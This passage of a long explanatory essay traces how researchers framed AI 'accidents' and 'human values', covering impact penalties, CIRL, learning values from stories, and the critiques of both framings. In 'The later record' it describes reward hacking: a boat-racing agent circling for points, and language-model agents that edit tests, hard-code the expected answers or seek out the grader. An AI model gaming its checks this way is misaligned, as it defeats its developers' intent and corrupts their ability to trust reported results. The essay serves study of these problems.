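| Goes round the vase, keeps the coats | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Does nothing | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 |

The comparison with standing still makes the robot go round the vase and leave people alone, but someone has to define "doing nothing". A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it on someone's foot. If a policy is already known to be safe, such as putting the box down gently, a designer could use that instead and let the robot look for improvements on it.

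The result also depends on how the designer describes the world and measures distance. A spinning fan can be described as constantly changing or as simply staying on. In the table, a coat counts as much as a vase, and the dust under the robot's wheels doesn't count at all. Anyone who builds an impact penalty has to make such choices, and they depend partly on what matters to people.

One could penalise the robot's potential influence instead of its actual effects, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not intend to use the water. Amodei and colleagues discussed measuring this influence by empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions could carry about the future state of its surroundings. But empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings more than how large its impact could be. A robot that can only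 choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has one bit of empowerment, while a robot that can make any of eight gestures in front of somebody who writes them down has three. Penalising empowerment could even lead the robot to destroy the vase, since that removes the option of breaking it later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested learning the penalty from many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. With a learned penalty, designers could avoid writing the distance measure by hand, but they would still have to decide which behaviour to train the robots towards.

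### How far the paper avoids values

A penalty on change also discourages useful changes. If a draught is about to blow the vase off a desk, a robot that catches it loses points for changing what would otherwise have happened. Amodei and colleagues saw this difficulty and wrote that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They would really like a system to understand the other agents around it, including people, and avoid harming "their interests".

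"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) three sentences in a list of ways to limit side effects. It calls CIRL "one approach" and adds that practical systems of this kind are still a long way off. The Berkeley group had offered CIRL as a definition of the whole value alignment problem, but the paper treats it as a possible tool for one part of that problem. The paper also describes two uses for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, neither of which is about finding out what people value in general. It can fix a reward function in advance, so that a robot can't tamper with it, or reduce the need for risky exploration by learning from demonstrations.

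"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also relies on human preferences when it assumes that change is usually bad. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects will tend to be harmful because the present state of the world may reflect human preferences, and that the environment is "already pretty good according to our preferences". A robot could therefore start out uncertain about its reward function but expect random changes to make things worse. This is close to Russell's uncertain machine, with an added bias towards leaving things as they are. The assumption is a judgement about what is good, though a sensible one for a tidy office.

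Elsewhere, the paper describes the goal in terms of the person who gives the task. Reward hacking is said to defeat "the designer's intent", and oversight is meant to satisfy the user. The paper never uses the words "aligned" or "alignment". "Value" occurs in technical terms such as "value function", in everyday phrases such as "practical value" and in the titles of cited works. The paper cites five technical papers from MIRI but not its 2014 agenda. Under the heading "Futurist Community", it describes the Future of Humanity Institute as studying how future systems might learn or carry out "humanity's preferences", which makes that work sound like another group's subject.

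Amodei and colleagues therefore largely avoided a theory of human values, but they still relied on value judgements. An accident has to be both unintended and harmful, and the designer's intent determines only whether it was unintended. Most of their examples, such as a broken vase or a mop in an electrical socket, involve harm that people can recognise without a theory.

### Reception

The paper's restrained wording suited its audience. Baum (2016), who ran a research institute on global catastrophic risk, wrote that October that many people in AI had reacted badly to the focus on superintelligence. At that summer's White House symposia on AI, Conn had watched researchers insist on discussing only short-term issues and then describe problems of control, transparency and bias in their own work. Olah (2016), announcing the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*,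 called most earlier discussion of the risks "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as minor today but important for future systems.

People who worried about the long term liked the paper too. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone. MIRI called the agenda very promising in a newsletter that also noted coverage by Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, highly recommended it as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund. He disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation, and Krakovna had commented on a draft. Their praise shows that the paper satisfied people already concerned about AI risk, but it is weaker evidence that the paper persuaded anyone else.

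The two vocabularies soon mixed. A research map from the Future of Life Institute lists several of the paper's oversight methods alongside CIRL. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) builds on the paper's problems and those of Russell and MIRI, and addresses how to create agents that behave in accordance with "the user's intentions". It uses MIRI's word, "alignment", but its standard is much closer to the designer's intent.

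### The later record

Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment for each problem, such as a room full of vases whose layout changes every time so that a robot can't memorise where they are. Researchers soon built small environments of this sort, including a set of simple grid worlds that a group at DeepMind published in 2017. Each had a reward that the agent could see and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Standard learning programs often earned plenty of reward but did badly on the hidden score.

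Video games produced unplanned examples of reward hacking. An agent trained to earn points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. By 2018 researchers were collecting such cases in a public list. These cases were good evidence that reward hacking was common, though usually the only damage was a spoiled experiment.

By 2025 and 2026, reward hacking had become a practical problem in language models and the agents built from them. Developers train many of these systems on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Some models have learned to edit the tests, to write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, or to search for the grading program. Agents with wide access to computers have more ways to hack their rewards than a robot in a small simulated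 room. As "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted, reward hacking became more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

In his interview with Conn, Amodei described the systems of 2016 as literal-minded, lacking the common sense that tells a person not to knock over the vase. He hoped that later systems would have more of it. His explanation fits recent language models less well, because they have much more common sense, and some of them, when asked about a hack afterwards, correctly answer that the user would not have wanted it. This is consistent with Soares's earlier argument that a machine may understand what its designers meant without acting on it.

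## What did these authors mean by "human values"?

Between 2014 and 2016, researchers used "human values" to mean at least six things: a utility function, the preferences that people's behaviour reveals, the interests of humanity, the interests of a machine's operators, a society's moral norms, and what people would want on reflection. The choice of meaning makes no difference for many tasks, such as making coffee without knocking over a vase. It matters when what a person does, what is good for her and what she wishes she did differ.

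### A smoker and her robot

Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. Suppose she has a household robot that does the shopping, and one evening she runs out of cigarettes.

| What "values" means | Who used it | What the robot does | What would show it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility function over outcomes | Russell and the Berkeley group | Buys cigarettes only if she ranks a life with them above a life without | Her choices, given a correct theory of her mistakes |
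| Revealed preferences | Researchers using plain inverse reinforcement learning | Buys them | It predicts what she does next |
| The interests of humanity | MIRI in 2014 | Helps her quit, and protects people who breathe her smoke | People live longer and better |
| The interests of the operators | MIRI in 2016 | Helps her quit if she is the operator, but perhaps not if a tobacco company is | The operators do better by their own lights |
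| Moral norms | Conitzer and Rossi, in their grant projects | Lets an adult decide, and pays for the packet | People in her society find its conduct acceptable |
| What she would want on reflection | Yudkowsky | Helps her quit, if that wish would survive more knowledge and thought | Nothing that anyone can observe directly |

Some documents used several of these. MIRI's 2014 agenda, for instance, referred to both human interests and the operators' preferences.

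Researchers usually estimate a utility function from behaviour, so it is easy to confuse with revealed preferences. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 1 unit of pleasure now and does 1.5 units of harm to her health later, but in the moment she counts later harm at half. The cigarette then seems to be worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so she smokes it. Without the discounting, it is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A robot that assumes her behaviour reflects what she values buys the cigarettes, and one that corrects for the discounting doesn't. Both can predict her smoking perfectly, which is why Christiano thought predictive accuracy was the wrong target.

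The evidence is weakest for what she would want on reflection. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition concerns what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer, and nobody can ask that version of her. If she quits and is glad a year later, that is some evidence, but a sufficiently persuasive robot might have made her glad either way.

In *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, a 2015 collection from Edge, Yudkowsky hoped that superintelligent machines would pursue what is simply "good", meaning valuable and beneficial to intelligent life in the long term. A whole society can be wrong about what is good, so even unanimous approval would not prove that a machine had succeeded.

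### Russell's technical sense

Russell's use of "values" included everyday preferences. In one example from his 2015 essay for Edge, a robot with an English owner learns how desirable tea is "in all circumstances". His earlier wording suggested moral values more strongly. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes his 2014 contrast between a machine's utility function and "the values of the human race".

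Both uses appear in Russell's slides for a January 2017 conference (Future of Life Institute, 2017). The robot's only objective is to realise human values, but under the heading "Value alignment" it learns a "value function", which Russell described as a succinct explanation of what another agent is doing. An explanation of the smoker's behaviour would account for her smoking, whether or not she approves of it.

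Russell explained the difference between the ordinary and technical senses of "values" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He returned to the passage after Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, wrote that people do not agree on the values with which AI should align, and Gardels printed his reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell wrote that in ordinary usage, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly utility, which measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He meant the technical sense, and said he just wanted machines to give him the right pizza and not accidentally destroy the human race. He thought it would be clearer to talk about preferences.

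On this account, machines should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating their predictions as uncertain and incomplete. Designers should avoid the mistake of "putting in values." Russell thought it was feasible to have billions of separate models, one for each person, since Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles.

Asking which life the smoker would prefer is a better test than asking which packet she picks up, but it is harder to check because nobody actually chooses between whole lives. Russell therefore uses "preferences" to mean something closer to what people would want on reflection than the word usually suggests.

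He also denied that machines need moral values to settle dilemmas. He argued that they could get most dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, and that the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ethics must be finished before work on preventing extinction can start, but it is less reassuring for people harmed when a machine gets an ordinary dilemma wrong.

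### Adding people up

The clarification addresses the charge that a few programmers would install their own moral code. It leaves open what a machine should do when people's preferences conflict. Russell's example was a simple utilitarian machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. If an action affects only Chinese people, the machine follows their supposedly communitarian preferences, and if it affects only Americans, the machine follows their supposedly individualist ones. Russell pointed out that any decision-maker, whether an AI system, the United Nations, Microsoft or God, has to make trade-offs when an action affects both groups.

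Behaviour alone does not show how to compare one person's utility with another's. Suppose smoking in the kitchen raises the smoker's utility by 2 units and lowers her flatmate's by 3. The total is −1, so a machine that maximises total utility would stop her. Multiplying all the smoker's utilities by five would not change her choices, but the total would become 10 − 3 = 7, and the machine would let her smoke. Somebody has to choose a common scale, and that choice determines how much each person counts.

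Russell did not rely on the sum alone, either. He told Gardels that if someone's religious belief requires killing you for no other good reason, your right to life trumps the belief every time. A plain sum has no such rule, so it would favour a killing that gave 1,000 believers 1 unit each and took 900 from the victim. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims that resist this kind of adding up.

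In a 2016 essay for Scientific American, Russell also wrote that some people are simply evil and that robots should neither help nor emulate them. A robot that follows this advice must be able to tell who is evil, which it can't do from a record of everyone's preferences alone. So "whose values?" becomes a question about how to combine preferences, and Russell's answers depend on moral judgements that his technical sense of "values" leaves out.

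### Sotala's complaint

Some researchers doubted that preferences were the right thing to learn. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) complained that no proposal, from inverse reinforcement learning to Yudkowsky's extrapolation, had satisfactorily defined human values. This was partly internal criticism, since he listed MIRI as one of his affiliations.

Economists can treat a preference as a black box that takes in the state of a person and the world and outputs a choice. Sotala thought that ignoring what happens inside the box was a worse problem than the best-known objection, which is that people choose inconsistently. In a test called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. In a model based only on their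 choices, they would prefer fewer treats.

Treating values as a black box also leaves out people's reasons for holding them. American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height, which would have made every flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine given only the fact that landowners want unlimited ownership could not predict how much aeroplanes would bother them. It would also need their reasons for wanting land to work out that they lose very little.

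Sotala's own definition starts from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes the reward an agent gets now from the value of a state, the reward it can expect from that state onward. He suggested that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has previously received rewards, so that she comes to value them for their own sake. The brain might store part of this information as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that goes with a concept. For example, someone who was assaulted may come to fear the street where it happened. A learning program does something similar when it passes the value of a state back to the states that lead to it.

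In Sotala's proposal, a value learner would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It would judge its own actions the same way, so it must not rewrite her brain if doing so would go against her values. It could nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, as long as they would approve of the nudging by their present values. This condition protects people only if the machine has learned those present values correctly.

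The smoker is a hard case for this account. Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and Sotala gave priority to liking because wanting without liking seemed to him closer to a compulsion. If the smoker craves cigarettes but doesn't enjoy them, the robot should help her quit. But if she enjoys every one and hates being a smoker, the robot has to weigh these two feelings against each other. It could try to predict which one would feel right to her after she had thought it over, but Sotala expected such conclusions to depend on the order in which people consider things.

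He called his preference for liking a preliminary conjecture. His account answered his complaint with a definition, but he admitted that it did not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. He also admitted that it was not yet specific enough to make new predictions, so nobody could yet test it.

### Values from stories

At the same AAAI conference in February 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed using stories to teach machines human values, by which they meant a society's rules of acceptable behaviour. Riedl called this teaching "machine enculturation" in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016). Riedl and Harrison argued that stories contain tacit knowledge, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* described as rules that people seem to know instinctively but struggle to explain.

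Georgia Tech's announcement *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) gives the example of a robot that must pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The fastest way is to rob the pharmacy. The researchers' system, Quixote, rewards the robot for behaving like the protagonist of a story, who waits in line and pays.

*Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) tested the idea in Pharmacy World, a small simulated town with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring drugs home, preferably strong ones. It could buy them with money and a prescription, or steal them.

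Riedl and Harrison began with a plot graph, which shows the events in a story, which of them must come before others and which never occur together. Their graph allowed 213 different stories, which they arranged as a branching tree so that the agent could keep track of its place in a story. For each event that moved the story forward, the agent earned 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that included the event, so an event in half the stories earned it 5. It lost 1 point for any other action.

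After 200,000 practice runs, the agent had learned to get a prescription at the clinic, withdraw money and buy the strong drugs. Each medical examination had a 25% chance of failing. If the clinic's examination failed, the agent tried the doctor. If the doctor's examination failed too, which should happen about 6% of the time, the agent bought the weak drugs. It did not steal in any of these cases.

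But Harrison and Riedl had drawn the plot graph by hand, with no theft in it, and had also matched its events to the simulation themselves. The experiment shows that such rewards can keep a learning program to acceptable behaviour once somebody has specified what is acceptable, but not that a program can learn this from stories.

Later in 2016, Harrison and Riedl's *Learning From Stories* used real stories, collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but the scenario was a bank robbery. Without stories, an agent rewarded for reaching the end of the scenario had the police arrest the robber before he took any money. When the agent was instead rewarded for the robber getting away with the money, he emptied the cash register and left without dealing with anyone. Harrison and Riedl counted both as failures because neither matched the plots that people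 had written. Quixote's task was to act out a robbery the way the storytellers expected one to go.

That makes sense for video game characters, the paper's main application. But it is incomplete as a way to teach values, because stories also describe how people usually misbehave, and somebody has to decide which characters a robot should copy. The values also depend on who tells the stories. Storytellers from 1950, for example, would have taught the smoker's robot to offer guests a cigarette. When the host of Science Friday suggested that Riedl was putting his own moral values into the robot, Riedl replied that they were the values of "whomever we choose to tell the stories".

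*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019), a later project that included Riedl and Harrison, describes learning norms from a children's comic strip. It presents this as a complement to learning from behaviour and a starting point that other methods could build on.

### Gabriel's distinctions

Gabriel, who worked at DeepMind, compared three formulations of the goal: the purpose "we really desire" (Wiener), human values (the Asilomar principles), and the user's intentions (a 2018 agenda by DeepMind researchers). He thought these differed significantly, and discussed six things a machine might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

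A machine that follows instructions literally gives its user what he asked for instead of what he wanted, as happened to Midas. A machine that grasps its user's intention avoids this problem, but the intention itself may be harmful or mistaken. Revealed preferences may be harmful or mistaken too, and they have two further weaknesses. Many people have preferences about how others live in private, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want very little. A robot that served only the preferences of someone with few opportunities would help to keep her in that position.

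Correcting people's preferences for ignorance and poor reasoning is not enough, because a rational and well-informed person may still want to hurt someone. Interests, such as health, education and friendship, are easier to agree on, and researchers can collect evidence about them. But stealing may be in a person's interest. Gabriel therefore preferred to align the machine with values, by which he meant what an individual or society believes it morally ought to do.

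One advantage of a moral principle is that it can combine the other targets. Gabriel's example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else. A robot that followed it would buy the smoker her cigarettes but object if she lit one beside her flatmate's baby. Choosing the principle is difficult. Gabriel wanted a fair way to select principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than have researchers look for the true moral theory and program it in.

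He also doubted that engineers could solve the technical problem first and add whatever values people wanted later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, as utilitarianism does, and how to make such a system respect rights is less obvious. If he is right, Russell's technical sense of value already favours some moral views over others.

### Still imprecise

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) found the same confusion in a much larger literature. For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, they examined 172 papers, 85 of them in full, from a search that ended in November 2023. Researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and often defined value alignment shallowly or not at all. The field may be even vaguer, since the reviewers' screening favoured papers that attempted a definition. One person coded the papers, so the themes partly reflect that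 person's judgement.

The reviewers proposed treating values as general and abstract, goals as what those values call for in a particular situation, and preferences as priorities among options. For example, a smoker might value her health, have the goal of quitting by summer, and still prefer a cigarette tonight.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 papers and reported that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. The sample partly explains the emphasis on preferences, because they started from four influential papers, mostly about training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and then collected work that cited them.

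Some of the figures are also less reliable than they look. Two of the researchers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, which is only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, which is 0.47 on the same scale.

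## What does each framing leave out?

The accident framing leaves out harm that a system's designer intended or accepted. The value framing, as the Berkeley group formalised it in 2016, leaves out disagreement about what people want. Neither omission matters much when a cleaning robot breaks a vase, because almost everybody agrees it shouldn't have. The omissions matter more when the designer, the user and the other people affected want different things.

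### One broken vase

A robot that earns 10 points for moving a box and loses 1 for going round the vase in its path knocks the vase over. Amodei and colleagues blame a reward function that covers only the box. In their framing, the designer is responsible because she really wanted the box moved subject to "common-sense constraints", and a repair is anything that makes the robot go round vases it has never seen before, such as a penalty for changing its surroundings.

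Russell rejected the excuse that a wrong utility function is not the AI system's fault, so he would say that the robot failed to learn what people care about. A robot can't be held legally liable, so in practice the blame falls on the researchers who never made such learning part of its job. On this view, a fix would give the robot a reason to find out whether anyone minds if the vase breaks.

The two repairs often, but not always, lead to the same behaviour. Suppose one robot loses 2 points for breaking anything, and another has learned exactly what its owner wants.

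| The vase | Robot with a penalty for breakage | Robot that has learned its owner's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The owner would lose 20 points if it broke | Goes round | Goes round |
| The owner was about to throw it away | Goes round, wasting a point | Knocks it over |
| A visitor owns it and would lose 20 points; the robot's owner would lose half a point | Goes round | Knocks it over |

The first robot doesn't consider whether anyone minds what it does. The second considers the visitor only if its owner cares about her or the designer makes the robot account for her too. Russell wanted machines to serve everyone, but the 2016 game included only one human.

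### Harm that the designer accepts

Suppose a video company wants people to watch for as long as possible. Its program learns to pick videos that keep them watching, and some teenagers stop sleeping properly. The company expected this and is happy with the viewing figures.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) counts only unintended harm as an accident. If a program causes harm while doing what its designers intended, and the result surprises nobody, no accident has happened under this definition.

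Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, objected to the assumption that designers mean well, because the people who control a system can knowingly choose an objective that is bad for people with less power. One of their examples is screen addiction, which they thought had not yet meaningfully influenced companies' decisions. Another is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which exposed subscribers' records and led to a lawsuit. American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe thought it unclear whether Netflix would have backed down without that protection.

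Some harm comes from building a system, before it acts. Developers of facial recognition need millions of photographs of faces, and developers of many other systems pay people badly to label disturbing images. A penalty on a robot's side effects can't prevent these harms, because it applies only to what the robot does.

The value framing covers the video company's program if "human values" includes the viewers' values. If the term means only the operator's values, the program is already aligned.

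Amodei and colleagues left such harms out deliberately, though they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and policy. That is a good answer to a charge of indifference, but the title "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still makes it easy to mistake the paper's five problems for the whole of AI safety.

### The case for speaking of accidents

The narrow definition made the work easier to start. A researcher can fill a simulated room with vases, try two different penalties and count the breakages. She can do this without a theory of ethics and without believing that anyone will ever build a superintelligent machine. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) similarly argue that researchers find it much easier to do technical work on systems that exist, and to judge whether it succeeded. Anyone who justifies an experiment by its benefits for future systems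 also has to assume that the lessons will carry over.

A dispute in autumn 2016 suggests the appeal of a vocabulary that sceptics could share. Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, wrote that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. His survey had asked them only when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell, who had himself chosen that answer, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had not asked about danger. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

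More than a year after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, one supporter of the accident framing argued online that disputes over AI risk were partly about words. People used "AI risk" both for every danger from AI and for catastrophic accidents in particular. Someone who doubted a catastrophe but worried about smaller accidents could therefore seem to dismiss the whole subject. The term "AI accidents" would put a self-driving car crash, the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 and a paper clip maximiser on a single scale, and people could disagree about how far up the scale to worry. An official could then bring up the largest accidents in a meeting without seeming to talk about science fiction.

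The word "accident" appeared in discussions of AI before Amodei and colleagues' paper, which seems to have been the first to define it for machine learning. In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel "True Names", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned that the more freedom we give our servants to choose how they carry out our wishes, the more we expose ourselves to "accidents and incidents". In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price quoted Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as saying that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

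Some readers of the online argument were not persuaded. One thought researchers would agree to prevent accidents while thinking only of self-driving cars, so their agreement would reveal nothing about their views on superintelligence. Another said the phrase calls to mind robots bumping into things, and feared that people doing ordinary robotics would relabel their work to attract safety funding, just as chemists had once relabelled theirs as nanotechnology.

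The best objection was that "accident" suggests a departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the machines that worried Bostrom would do harm by working normally. A paper clip maximiser fits the formal definition of an accident, since nobody intended the result. But the supporter wanted a term newcomers would understand without a definition, and the ordinary meaning of "accident" might mislead them.

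*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 papers, offers some later evidence that people can work on safety without sharing the worry about superintelligence. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour such as resisting correction, included the papers that directly discussed existential risk. However, the reviewers searched for papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in statistics, so the search was likely to find a lot of work on noise. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the writing on value alignment appears.

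### What went wrong in practice

Raji and Dobbe compared three of the paper's five problems with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads, so it expected failures and employed a human operator to catch them, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

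The other crash happened in Florida in May 2016, the month before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck because the system could not tell the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, but he had come to rely on it and did nothing because he didn't realise he needed to step in.

Both crashes were unintended and harmful. But Amodei and colleagues trace accidents to a wrong objective, careless training or some other mistake in implementing machine learning, while the investigators looked at least as closely at managers and drivers. Better software or a manager who checked on the operators might have saved the woman in Tempe. The value framing doesn't help either, because the engineers, the operator and the pedestrian presumably all wanted the car to stop.

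Raji and Dobbe's third case is about systems that are hard to check against their real objective. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a version of IBM's Watson that was meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy laws prevented it from using patient records, so Watson drew on medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not adapt to a new drug that changed the lung cancer guidelines based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. They say the programme closed as a result, but they date the drug's breakthrough to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the closure.

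Their more general point holds even though the dates are muddled. Some tasks suit machine learning better than others, and IBM had more success with genetic data, which laboratories record consistently. Three cases are too few to show how often failures have such causes, but they do show that a list of technical faults can miss what investigators would most want to change.

### Harms that were already happening

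Critics made a broader complaint in 2016. In June, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that the worry about superintelligence was "a distraction" from discrimination by existing systems. That October, in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI without an agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. Much of their criticism applies to value alignment and to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", though they mentioned neither.

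Some of their examples fit the accident framing well. For example, a program that predicted complications from pneumonia advised doctors to send asthma patients home, even though they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the program's records of people who had needed further care. Amodei and colleagues could have used this as an example of bad training data.

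Police in Chicago used another program to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. According to a study that Crawford and Calo cite, it made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. A more accurate program might do better, but improving it would not settle Crawford and Calo's other question, which was whether the police were using similar techniques to identify officers likely to commit misconduct.

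They praised existing methods for building users' values into technology, but observed that these often assume somebody will build the system. Both framings share this limitation. A penalty on side effects, or a game with a hidden reward function, can help a designer improve a robot, but is little help to a town deciding whether to have one.

Defenders of long-term research had good replies to the charge of distraction. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. They also asked whether we should ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away. But they were answering Etzioni, and their comparisons show that distant dangers deserve some attention, but not that present harms were already getting enough. Russell had also argued in his 2015 essay for Edge that household robots and self-driving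 cars were a "much more immediate reason" to study value alignment.

Another reply is that the accident framing can include many present harms. The supporter of "AI accidents" counted inadvertently racist algorithms in the justice system as accidents, whereas Amodei and colleagues had listed fairness separately. It is therefore unclear whether one of Crawford and Calo's main examples counts as an accident. In that example, software for judges was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag a defendant as a future offender if the defendant was black rather than white.

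Harding and Kirk-Giannini would remove the boundary. They count any research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe. They note that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text that developers trained them on. They cite the definition of an accident as evidence that safety researchers already think this way, but the word "unintended" makes that definition narrower than theirs. Their definition would cover the video company.

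They also argue that their conception would reduce harm most, because funders would rank projects purely by the harm each is expected to prevent. This is nearly true by definition. People who disagree about priorities mostly disagree about how much harm each project would prevent, and a wider definition of the field won't provide those estimates.

### Missing information or disagreement?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety because these are not mainly about harm. Such questions are central to the main criticism of value alignment. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) accuse researchers of assuming that an answer exists and the machine has yet to learn it, even when people have not agreed on any standard and so there is no answer to learn. Gilbert was working at Russell's centre in Berkeley at the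 time.

Dobbe and colleagues compare the mistake to the philosophical view that some exact number of grains makes a heap of sand, even if nobody knows the number, and that more information might reveal it. If no such number exists, people have to draw the line themselves, and different communities may draw it in different places.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) assumes that the human already has a fixed reward function for the robot to discover. Suppose a town buys a robot to look after a park. Half the residents want a playground and half want a quiet garden. The robot could learn every resident's preferences perfectly and still not know what to build. If its designers had modelled the town as one person with a single reward function, the robot would see equal support for both plans and conclude that this person doesn't care which one it builds.

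Even one person may have no preference to discover. In an example from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), somebody picks Lisbon over Barcelona. She may prefer Lisbon, she may have been unable to rank the two cities and picked one arbitrarily, or she may have reasoned her way into a preference while deciding. An observer sees only that she chose Lisbon. If she had valued the cities exactly equally, saving €10 on Barcelona would have decided it for her, but a small bonus often doesn't help people facing a hard choice.

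Dobbe and colleagues want developers to listen at every stage to objections from the people affected, and to treat dissent as a sign that the specification may need to change. This is sensible for decisions about a park, but it is less clear how it would work for a robot that has half a second to decide what to do about a vase. Somebody also still has to decide when the discussion is over.

Russell has answered part of the charge, the accusation that he expected everyone to want the same thing. He told Gardels that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of human values. He also called the variety of human values "far from impossible to handle". His proposal to model each person separately would keep the two park groups' preferences distinct when a machine weighed them. But the residents may also care who does the weighing, because they would have elected a council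 that chose the playground, but not a robot that did.

Others have tried to include the disagreement in the model. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) acknowledges that researchers have mostly considered a single operator, and describes Stuart Armstrong's proposal to combine people's ordinary preferences with their preferences about preferences. Something similar might help in the park, since residents who disagree about the playground may still agree that it should be settled by a vote, and a machine could learn that. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) treats disagreement as a reason for designers to be unsure which norms are right, and even whether there is a truth about norms. They then need some other justification for the norms they build in.

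The charge has the most force for machines that act on behalf of whole communities. It has much less force for the dangers that worried Russell most, since almost everyone agrees that the human race should survive. The charge also applies to the accident framing, which avoids the argument about the park only by letting the robot's designer decide what the robot is for.

### One problem or two?

LaCroix's definition covers most of both framings. On this definition, a value alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective differs from what the person really wants or one of them has information that the other lacks. Side effects and reward hacking come under the first condition. LaCroix puts unsafe exploration, distributional shift and the difficulty of oversight under the second, along with the Berkeley game, in which only the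 human knows the reward function.

LaCroix's main example, predictive policing, has both faults. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a year, and each police patrol makes 10 arrests. The police start with two patrols in one district and one in the other, so they make 20 arrests in the first and 10 in the second. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to arrests will keep this arrangement, and the next year's arrests will seem to confirm it. The objective is wrong because arrests measure where the police go as well as where crime happens. The residents are badly placed to correct it because they can't inspect the program.

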